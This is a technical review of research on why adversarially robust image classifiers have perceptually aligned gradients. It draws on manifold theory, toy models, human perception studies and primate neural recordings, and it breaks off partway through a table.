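A photograph of a cougar still looks like a photograph if the animal turns its head slightly, the light fades a little, or the coat darkens a shade. But almost any random change to the colour values just adds grain. Researchers therefore picture real images as lying on a data manifold, a thin region of pixel space. The directions in which an image can move a little and stay on the manifold form its tangent space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that just 216 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

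Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to explain why robust classifiers have readable gradients. They argue that robust training makes a classifier insensitive to changes that lead off the manifold. The remaining gradient points along the manifold, so it shows changes that a real image could undergo.

### A classifier with two inputs

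In a toy example, each picture has two colour values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every real picture. One class has x₁ = 2 and the other has x₁ = −2. A linear classifier computes f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and picks the first class if f is positive. The gradient of f is (a, b), and b is its off-manifold part.

Ordinary training never changes b, because b multiplies a value that is 0 in every training picture. It keeps whatever value it had at the random start. The table takes a = 1 and a picture of the first class, and gives the smallest l2 change that brings the picture to the boundary between the classes:

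| b | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient | Smallest change (x₁, x₂) | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | (−0.20, −0.60) | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | (−1.00, −1.00) | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | (−1.83, −0.55) | 1.92 |
| 0 | 0 | (−2.00, 0) | 2.00 |

With b = 3, the picture moves to (1.8, −0.6). It has hardly moved towards the other class, and its x₂ is now a value that no real picture has. The same happened to the frog with invisible noise. With b = 0.3, most of the change is towards the other class.

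Now add a robustness penalty λ(a² + b²) to the training loss. If the loss is the squared error and the classifier should output 2 for one class and −2 for the other, the total is

$$4(1-a)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

Its minimum is at a = 4/(4 + λ) and b = 0. With λ = 0.4, a falls only to 0.91. The penalty is the same for both weights, but only shrinking a makes the classifier fit the data worse.

Both l2 adversarial training and noise training penalise a linear classifier's weights in much this way. In a neural network, they penalise the length of the gradient when the input changes are small.

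Melamed and colleagues proved a version of the toy result for two-layer networks trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. They trained only the first layer. The parts of its weights that point outside the subspace stay at their random starting values, which leaves a gradient outside the subspace of length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where k of the m neurons are active and ℓ of the d input directions lie outside the subspace. If half the neurons were active and CIFAR-10 really filled only its 216 main directions, the bound would be 0.48. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on weight size reduce this gradient. A further theorem guarantees a small perturbation that flips the network's answer, but it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 figures, that allows only about eight neurons, so it says little about real classifiers.

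Real networks also behave less arbitrarily off the data manifold than the toy model does. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, gave CIFAR-10 pictures random new labels and altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network agreed with its new label. A network trained on these pictures can learn mainly from the noise-like patterns. On test pictures rebuilt so that only the features of a robust network were useful, it got 21% to 23% right, where chance is 10%. In a stricter control, where recognisable features pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was 11% to 14%. The noise-like patterns therefore overlap somewhat with recognisable ones, but the control result is so close to chance that it suggests the overlap is modest.

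### Two ratios and a theorem

Srinivas and colleagues split a random change u to an image x into a part in the tangent space and a part u_off at right angles to it. For one output f of the classifier, they measure the share of its reaction to noise that comes from the off-manifold part:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

A classifier is off-manifold robust to the extent that this ratio is small. A second ratio describes the gradient:

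$$\rho_2=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

Here ∇ᵒⁿf is the part of the gradient in the tangent space, so ρ₂ is the off-manifold share from the table above. Their theorem is that the two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise in the limit of small σ. This holds because a small change u moves the output by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With u_off in place of u, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes. Dividing this second average by the first gives ρ₂.

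The theorem is close to an identity and doesn't explain why training makes either ratio small. The off-manifold share also needs a baseline. If the tangent space has 128 of 3,072 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction has an off-manifold share of about 0.96, so even 0.8 would be well below chance. For larger noise, the result depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

### The gradient of an ideal classifier

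A gradient that lies in the tangent space of the data manifold may still not point toward a particular class, since moving a frog slightly to the left or dimming the light also changes an image along the manifold. To explain why gradients can be class-specific as well as realistic, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels whose contents are independent of the class. In a collection of cats and dogs photographed against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is the data manifold with the distractor masked out.

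They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability density of every class. Its gradient is the score of the class minus the score for images in general, and the general score is a weighted average over the classes:

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

Suppose such a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the target is "dog". Brightening a background pixel raises the log-density at a rate of 0.5 under both classes, so its gradient entry is 0.5 − (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0. For a pixel on the ear, the rates are 0.5 under "cat" and −0.3 under "dog", so the entry is −0.3 − (0.45 − 0.03) = −0.72. Following the gradient therefore changes the animal but not the background.

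This is the account's strongest link to visual counterfactuals, but it requires a clean split between signal and distractor. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a problem with many varied classes may have no distractor, because the background then carries information about the class. Perturbations based on an ideal ImageNet classifier might therefore justifiably alter some backgrounds. An ideal classifier is also undefined off the manifold, where the density of real photographs is zero, so they define it on slightly noisy images, as diffusion models do.

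### Measuring the gradients of trained networks

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) tested an early version of the idea in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks, then passed each attacked picture through a generative model trained on the same kind of images. They used the distance between the generative model's input and output to measure how far the picture was from that model's manifold. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks produced pictures closer to the manifold on all three datasets, and training with larger radii brought them closer still. They conjectured that ordinary training tilts the boundary between classes along directions in which the data hardly vary, as b = 3 does in the toy example, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

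Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how closely a gradient follows the data manifold by dividing the length of its tangent part by its full length. For their 144-dimensional CIFAR-10 manifold, a random vector has a score of about 0.22. Ordinary gradients had scores well above chance on all six datasets, but the score declined as a network fitted its training labels more closely. Training against l2 changes avoided this decline. In Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, the gradients of ordinary networks on face images had scores only slightly above chance. A search through a face generator steadily raised the network's confidence while the score stayed low, so high confidence does not show that the gradient follows the manifold.

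Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways: with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, with noisy images (which they call randomized smoothing), and with l2 adversarial training. They tried many strengths of each, with ten random seeds, and used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. Then they moved each image a fixed distance in a random direction, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

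All three objectives gave the same pattern. Networks with little or no robustness training reacted more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes. As the robustness term grew, the reaction to off-manifold changes fell steadily while the reaction to on-manifold changes stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, the on-manifold reaction fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. This gives three regimes:

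| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold changes | Reaction to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | strong | strong | high | like noise |
| Bayes-aligned | weak | strong | high | like a diffusion model's scores |
| excessive | weak | weak | low | less and less like the scores |

In the toy model's middle regime, b has shrunk while a is still near 1. In the excessive regime, the penalty is so large that a shrinks too. These regimes also fit the CIFAR-10 radius ablation, where an l2 radius of 0.1 looked too small and artefacts increased at radius 1. One weakness of the measurement is that its tangent space comes from a 128-dimensional autoencoder, which probably loses fine texture. If it does, the test counts real fur or feathers as off-manifold.

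To score the gradients, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the score from a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image, the score is

$$\nabla\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

They measured the similarity between the gradient and the score as 1 − LPIPS, treating both as images, so higher values mean more alike. They used σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, values they had chosen beforehand because the scores looked best there. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Pre-trained ImageNet networks followed the rising part of the curve.

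This is better evidence of realism than of class specificity. The main CIFAR-10 test added up the gradients of all ten classes, which removes most of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and compared the sum with the score for images in general. A second test, with a class-conditional diffusion model and the gradient of the predicted class, gave the same qualitative result, but the predicted class is the one the picture already shows. Nobody seems to have compared a robust classifier's gradient for a different target class with the ideal gradient.

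Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal and distractor separately in a small experiment. They placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to only the digit or only the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. But the letter is the same in every picture, so it is far easier to ignore than a natural background.

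### Is the search for the worst change necessary?

If small gradients are what matter, a network could learn them without training on attacked images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a large Swin Transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Its robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and it took about 60% of the computation. Its gradients also looked like those of the adversarially trained network. The correlation between the gradient's strength at each pixel and the edges in the photograph was +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the ordinary one.

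The penalty needs a network whose output varies smoothly with its input. A ResNet-50 with standard ReLU units, which have a sharp corner at zero, reached 6.8% robust accuracy with the penalty, while the same network with smooth GELU units reached 30.0%. With adversarial training, their robust accuracy differed by only a point. Searching for the worst change therefore seems to be a dependable way to make gradients small, and the readable gradients follow from that.

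### Training for aligned gradients

The theorem runs in both directions, so a network with gradients along the manifold should be insensitive to off-manifold changes. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training on unaltered images with an extra term that turns the gradient of each class towards a chosen target direction g:

$$L_{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

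The simplest targets point from the image towards a picture of class t, such as the average of the class or the nearest training picture. A more principled target is the difference between a diffusion model's score for class t and its score for images in general, which is the ideal classifier's gradient. They took both scores at a medium noise level, because the two scores are nearly identical at low noise and have little to do with the picture at high noise. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies were:

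| Training | Clean accuracy | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| aligned with nearest pictures | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| aligned with diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| adversarial, l2 radius 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Large targeted attacks on the aligned networks also added visible features of the target class. Against l2 changes of size 1, the version aligned with diffusion scores had 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with 18.8% for l2 adversarial training at radius 0.5. But it lost 15 points of clean accuracy. Raising λ made the gradients more aligned and the network more robust. Adding the alignment term to an existing l-infinity training method improved both its l2 and l-infinity robustness.

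The direction of the gradient is enough for robustness, even though the extra term puts no limit on its length. In the toy example, the distance to the boundary is 2|a|/√(a² + b²), which depends only on the ratio of b to a, so multiplying both weights by ten makes the classifier more confident but no easier to fool. Ganz and colleagues found something similar in two-dimensional data lying on a line. After ordinary training, the network had 0% accuracy under attack, although the attack was too weak to move a point into the other class's part of the line. With the alignment term, accuracy under attack was 75.5%.

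The result also holds at larger scale with a much cruder training target. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each photograph, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy. A photograph's edges are the same whatever the target class, so this link between alignment and robustness can't depend entirely on the gradient showing the right class.

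### How many images does a network accept as a cat?

The off-manifold account describes small changes around real photographs. The searches from random noise in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* explore pixel space far from them. The paper calls the images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% probability the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and its main measure of their variety is the participation ratio,

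$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along their j-th principal direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, so the images effectively vary in two directions. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network's images it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks about 250. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 has more than 130,000 out of 150,528, and photographs of a class have about 20.

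Adversarial examples have a geometric explanation. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. On CIFAR-10, if a set extends in d flat directions, the remaining directions contribute an average of (3,072 − d)/6 to its squared distance from a random point. This is 510 for d = 10 and 2 for d = 3,060. Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those whose classes had smaller dimensions were more robust, and a search from noise had to travel further to reach those classes.

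Searches for horse, dog and deer produced recognisable images of the animals in a network with 71.1% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of 8/255. The participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016, and all the images looked like noise. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the images varied matched those of real photographs little better than chance.

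The measurement has a built-in bias, though, because the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its images are still almost pure noise and must have a participation ratio near the maximum. Dimension and distance travelled are therefore not independent evidence.

In the toy, b = 0 gives perfect off-manifold robustness but does badly on the dimension measure. The classifier is as confident about (2, 5) as about (2, 0), so the set it accepts extends without limit along x₂. The two accounts differ because they consider searches from different starting pictures. With b = 0, a search from a real picture stays on the line of real pictures, but a search from (2, 5) never removes the 5. Off-manifold robustness may therefore be enough for counterfactuals that start from photographs, while those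 that start from other images also need a classifier that loses confidence off the manifold. This fits the seven-network comparison, where RATIO, trained to give low confidence on pictures of no class, gained its whole advantage over GU+FT on out-distribution images.

### Predictions for the four kinds of training

Neither account comes with separate predictions for each training threat model, but both imply some:

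| Training | Off-manifold account | Dimension account | Direct tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst l2 change | readable gradients at moderate radii | smaller sets | gradients only |
| worst l-infinity change | some off-manifold sensitivity may remain | smaller sets | dimension only |
| worst l1 change, multiple norms | readable gradients, if real variation is smooth | smaller sets | none |
| worst perceptual change | depends on which changes the distance exaggerates | smaller sets, if robust | none |
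| random noise | readable gradients at moderate noise | smaller sets, if robust | gradients only |
| common corruptions | gradients like noise | sets of nearly full dimension | none |

The l1 and l-infinity rows follow from another two-value example. Suppose real pictures are grey, so x₁ = x₂. The gradient is then a times the direction that brightens both values, plus b times the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The worst l-infinity change raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which here is √2 times the larger of |a| and |b|. Once |b| is smaller than |a|, l-infinity training no longer reduces it, even if the off-manifold share is still 0.45, as it is when a = 1 and b = 0.9. The worst l1 change raises the loss in proportion to the largest absolute gradient entry, here (|a| + |b|)/√2, so l1 training always pushes |b| down.

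If x₂ is 0 in all real pictures, as in the first toy, the roles reverse. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to change together, which is closer to the grey case. This would fit the CIFAR-10 ablation, in which the l-infinity network produced artefacts and the l1 network's pictures looked best. It would also explain why training against both norms works well. However, a two-dimensional toy is weak evidence about images with 3,072 dimensions, and an l2 penalty pushes b down in both cases.

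Suppose LPIPS reacts ten times as strongly to x₂ as to x₁ in the first toy example. The worst change within an LPIPS ball then raises the loss in proportion to √(a² + b²/100). A weight of b = 3 contributes 0.09 under the root, compared with 9 under l2. Perceptual training would therefore barely reduce such a weight, and a search with an l2 budget could exploit it. This is a more precise version of the suggestion that PAT's artefacts come from the uneven shape of the LPIPS ball. Measuring how PAT classifiers respond to on-manifold and off-manifold changes could test it.

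The off-manifold account has the most trouble explaining noise training. Besides their three main objectives, Srinivas and colleagues tried penalizing how much noise changes the network's output, which is similar to how RST-s was trained, and found readable gradients at intermediate strengths. Kaur and colleagues saw class features with a smoothed network, and *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that ordinary classifiers become somewhat able to generate images when noise is added during training. Yet the counterfactuals of RST-s barely changed. Its penalty may have been too small to leave the weak regime, although its 71.4% l2 robust accuracy makes that unlikely. Alternatively, its gradient may be readable at the photograph but not a short distance away, since the theorem covers only small changes and the counterfactual budget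 was 2.5.

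## Do people see the target class?

A comparison of a robust classifier's gradient with a diffusion model's score involves only networks, so it can't show whether people see the target class in an altered picture. That requires asking people, and the answer depends on how they are asked. In the user study by Boreiko and colleagues, the 18 researchers knew the target class of every change they rated. A harder test is to ask people what the picture shows without naming a target.

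### A nine-way test on altered photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran such a test with 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons in random positions: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. These groups replace ImageNet's 1,000 fine-grained classes, many of which most people couldn't name. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, and the researchers used errors on those to estimate how often each person answered at random and correct for it.

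The changes came from four ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and three trained against l2 changes of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, PGD was used to find a change that moved the network's prediction either away from the correct class or towards one of the other eight. The largest budget in the main analysis was an l2 distance of 30, the same distance as shifting every colour value by 0.077. That is 2.5 times the budget of 12 that Boreiko and colleagues used on ImageNet, but much less than 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of up to 30 do not alter people's answers.

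With the radius-3 network and the full budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Changes from the ordinary network had almost no effect. But a counterfactual must also look like a new class, and these answers don't show that, because a person who can't recognise anything still has to press one of the nine buttons. The targeted changes are better evidence. With the networks trained at radius 3 and 10, people chose the target class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

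As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class until the budget ran out. A budget of 30 covers about 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, so the result is mostly the original with a faint overlay. People hardly ever reported the target. The same length of change works when a robust network chooses its direction and fails when it points straight at a real example of the class. The next table gives the budget at which the effect on people's choice of the target first exceeded 10%:

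| Source of the change | l2 budget needed |
|---|---|
| l2 training, radius 3 | 9 |
| l2 training, radius 10 | 11 |
| blending with a target photograph | 47 |
| l2 training, radius 1 | 196 |
| ordinary training | not reached |

The largest budget in the experiment was 50, so 196 must be an extrapolation, and we can conclude from it only that the radius-1 network hardly worked. The order of the radii agrees with Boreiko and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Divided by 7 to allow for picture size, radii of 1, 3 and 10 become about 0.14, 0.43 and 1.43. The first is close to the radius of 0.1 that they found too small, the second is inside the range that worked well, and the third is above the radius of 1 at which artefacts increased.

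Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network, trained the same way from a different random start. This is fairer than a comparison with the network used to design the changes, since nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system. People needed a change about twice as large as the second network did to lose the original class at the same rate. A robust network is therefore still more sensitive than a person to changes of this kind, and people will not see the target class in some pictures that the network confidently assigns to it.

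The loss of the original class was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste doesn't explain the results. Earlier perturbations from ordinary networks had fooled people only when they had little time to look. The effect also held for other starting pictures. People chose the target 51% of the time for photographs of the nine groups from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for uniform noise. The figure for noise is less impressive than it looks, because the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some targets, and noise has no original object to compete with the target. A faint suggestion of a bird may therefore be enough to make "bird" the best of nine answers.

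Networks trained against l-infinity changes steered people's answers significantly less well than those trained against l2 changes, which fits the weaker FIDs of l-infinity networks. The generation budget mattered less, since l2 and l-infinity budgets had comparable effects on visual inspection, though the l2 images looked slightly cleaner. The evidence is limited because the study covers essentially one architecture, some images had only two raters, and the nine groups are coarse. Someone who answers "cat" may have seen a cat's face on a dog, but the answer is little evidence of whether they could tell a cheetah from a cougar.

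### Do standard attack budgets already change labels?

Robustness tests use limits much smaller than 30, on the assumption that a person would give the same label before and after the attack. For CIFAR-10, the l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.74. Augustin and colleagues began to see features of the target class at an l2 length of about 1, so these numbers alone make the assumption doubtful.

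Bartoldson and colleagues, who estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, collected the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under attack. Three people labelled the attacked versions and later the originals, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

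The 10% estimate may be too high, because it is based on people's errors on the attacked pictures, and people also mislabel some untouched pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The 727 invalid pictures are 7.3% of the test set, and those to which people and the network gave the same wrong label are 2.8%. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures on which the attack failed. All three raters belonged to the research team, so the exact shares could easily shift with a larger panel.

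Even so, more than a quarter of this network's errors under attack were on pictures that people could no longer label reliably. Its robust accuracy was 73.7%, the best at the time, and 79.5% on only the pictures that people could still label reliably. An attack of the same size on an ordinary network would mostly add fine grain without changing the label. So the share of "successful attacks" that are really counterfactuals should grow as networks become more robust.

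Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, adds two examples from a different kind of defence, which combines predictions from many layers of one network at several resolutions. Attacks within 8/255 made the classifier label a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly gave the same wrong answers. Two hand-picked pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but they make it less likely that the effect is specific to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

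### Model metamers and training on random changes

None of these studies compares a search for the worst change with random changes of the same size. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did so in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using images called model metamers. A model metamer produces nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph, although its pixels may be very different. They made each one by starting from white noise and following the gradient until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of the photograph. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both pictures the same class. If the network ignores only what people ignore, a person should also recognise the photograph's class in the metamer.

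Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results. Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks, and people recognised metamers from each one significantly more often than metamers from the ordinary networks. Their late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs.

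The control networks were trained on random changes of the same type and size, with no search for the worst one, and their metamers did not show the same benefit. A smoothness penalty, which suppresses fine grain while the metamer is being made, helped an ordinary network somewhat but much less than adversarial training did. So removing grain does not fully explain the improvement, which depends on the search when the changes are of equal size.

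The restriction to equal size matters for noise training. A random change of length 3, the usual l2 radius for ImageNet, typically shifts each colour value by about 0.008. The noise in Kaur and colleagues' main experiment, with σ = 0.5, is about 65 times as strong. Training on weak random changes has so little effect on a network because their effects on the output mostly cancel, as the linear example given earlier shows. Feather and colleagues' control therefore isolates what the search contributes, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a network trained on heavy noise, let alone a smoothed one.

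No study has shown people perturbations from perceptually trained networks or networks trained for common corruptions, which are two of the four training families. The nearest substitute for corruption training comes from Feather and colleagues, who tested two networks trained on stylised photographs, which keep an object's shape but change its texture. These networks' metamers were no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks.

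Metamers also differ from counterfactuals as a test, because the search for a metamer starts from noise and has no distance limit. It explores the huge set of images that a network accepts as a cat, so a network can have unrecognisable metamers while its changes to real photographs remain readable. This may be why robust accuracy was a poor guide to how recognisable metamers were. The two were correlated across 26 networks (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest as a group. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that filters its activations before downsampling had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first stage is modelled on the primate visual cortex.

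The harder a network's metamers were for people to recognise, the harder they usually were for other networks too. This suggests that much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is specific to the network that produced it. Averaging over many networks should therefore cancel that part and leave something people can recognise.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, used 270 publicly available ImageNet networks to attack 200 photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies with every network and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. People who saw only the averaged perturbation named the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers didn't test people on perturbations from a single network, but a VGG-16 network not used in the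 averaging identified the class from 5.5% of those perturbations and 56% of the averaged ones.

These attacks had no target class, however. The averaged perturbation was mostly a negative of the original object, so adding it to the photograph weakened that object's features, and people recognised what was being removed. Menn and colleagues report that targeted attacks tend to add features of the new class, but the 80.7% comes from the untargeted test. The result still narrows the contrast between ordinary and robust networks, because ordinary perturbations also contain some recognisable structure under the noise. Adversarial training changes how much of that structure one network's perturbation shows without averaging.

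### Searching for pictures that split robust networks

The study by Reznik and colleagues, in which robust ImageNet classifiers matched people's choices no better than a coin toss, seems to contradict all this. Their method explains much of the difference. They looked for controversial stimuli, which are images that two classifiers assign to different classes with high confidence. For classifiers 1 and 2 and classes A and B, the search minimises

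$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the value is 0.21. If the second classifier gives B only 0.01, the value rises to 4.71. The value is therefore low only when each classifier is confident in its own class. The search adjusted the input of the image generator BigGAN, whose class setting could mix A and B, instead of altering pixels directly. The images therefore contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits had searched in pixel space. In that work, people tended to agree with the robust network over an ordinary one, but images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable.

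Reznik and colleagues used four classifiers and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. Ten people judged each image by choosing between A and B, with no time limit. The classifiers failed even on images that all ten people labelled alike, with averages between 45.3% and 54.5%.

Selecting images on which classifiers disagree forces their average to about 50%, however well they match people on other images. For example, if there are two possible answers and two classifiers each match people on 95% of pictures, with independent errors, they disagree on 9.5% of pictures and each matches people on half of those. One classifier could still have scored well above 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. So none of the four classifiers came close to dividing these images as people do, but the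 50% average doesn't measure how often they would disagree with people on pictures chosen in some other way.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how two classifiers can disagree even when the changes that fool them are readable. Real pictures have x₂ = 0, and a person looks only at x₁. Let one classifier compute x₁ + 0.3x₂ and the other x₁ − 0.3x₂. Starting from the real picture (2, 0), the shortest path to either classifier's boundary changes x₁ by 1.83 and x₂ by only 0.55, so a person would see most of the change as movement towards the other class. At (0.5, 3), however, the classifiers disagree, since the first outputs 1.4 and the second −0.4. The person agrees with the first classifier there, but with the second at (−0.5, 3), where the two disagree again.

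Gaziv and colleagues followed one network's gradient from a picture, as in the first case, which is also how a visual counterfactual is made. Reznik and colleagues searched for points like the last two. The same network could therefore produce both a 60% success rate for targeted changes and chance agreement on controversial images.

Reznik and colleagues offer another explanation, that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images. This is true but can't be the whole answer. The pictures that changed people's minds in the nine-way test were up to ten times the training radius from the original, so they too lay outside the region covered by training. The type of adversarial training could also matter. The four classifiers had l-infinity training, which steered people's answers less well than l2 training in the nine-way test, and nobody has made controversial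 stimuli for l2-trained ImageNet networks.

The 17 other robust classifiers, which the search did not target, matched individual people 14 points less often than people matched one another. The test images came from a search for robust networks' mistakes, so this gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary pictures. Robust accuracy didn't predict which of the 17 agreed best with people, just as it didn't predict which networks' metamers people could recognise. Once a network is robust, further gains in robust accuracy seem to do little for either.

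### Do the changes carry over to the brain?

Neural recordings offer a test that doesn't depend on how a question is worded or how many response buttons there are. Most of these recordings come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of the pathway that supports object recognition.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They fitted each network's activations to the responses of recording sites in a monkey's face-selective regions, using 800 natural images, and the two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps meant to gradually raise or lower a site's firing, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day. Over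 the five most reliable sites, the correlation between the intended and actual steps in firing averaged 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey the figures were 0.711 and 0.308.

The robust network's changes emphasised the outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports the same pattern from a wider evaluation, and its abstract links failed control to fine-grained changes that neurons respond to weakly. The comparisons cover only a few sites, all chosen for reliability in regions that respond most to faces. But each comparison keeps the architecture fixed and is repeated in a second animal, so they are among the cleaner tests of what adversarial training adds.

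A stronger neural response doesn't imply that a person sees the target class. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network model to design image changes that raise the activity of chosen IT sites without affecting their neighbours. In three example sites, activity rose by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations of the site's normal variation, which took it beyond its usual range. For arbitrary combinations of ten sites, the increase was about 2.7 standard deviations, less than the model had predicted. The researchers judged most of these changes to be nearly invisible. Neurons late in the visual pathway can evidently respond strongly to a change that a person would barely notice, so this kind of neural control is evidence only that the model and the brain are sensitive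 to the same changes.

So far there are only predictions for the human brain, because nobody has yet shown these images to a person in a scanner. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted many networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs, then searched for changes to a picture that would alter the predicted response of a brain region. Changes designed with one ordinary network had little effect on the predictions of the others. Those designed with robust networks transferred better, mainly to other robust networks. When the search had to change the predicted response by a fixed amount, the robust networks also produced recognizable changes. For a region that responds to faces, the picture became more or less face-like, and for one that responds to places, people in the picture turned into background.

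Transfer between robust networks may be a poor stand-in for transfer to people. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, took pairs of object categories and found the direction in each network's activations, or in a monkey's neural responses, that best separates the two. The position of an image along that direction shows how strongly the observer leans towards one category. They then correlated these positions, image by image, between observers:

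| Pair of observers | Correlation |
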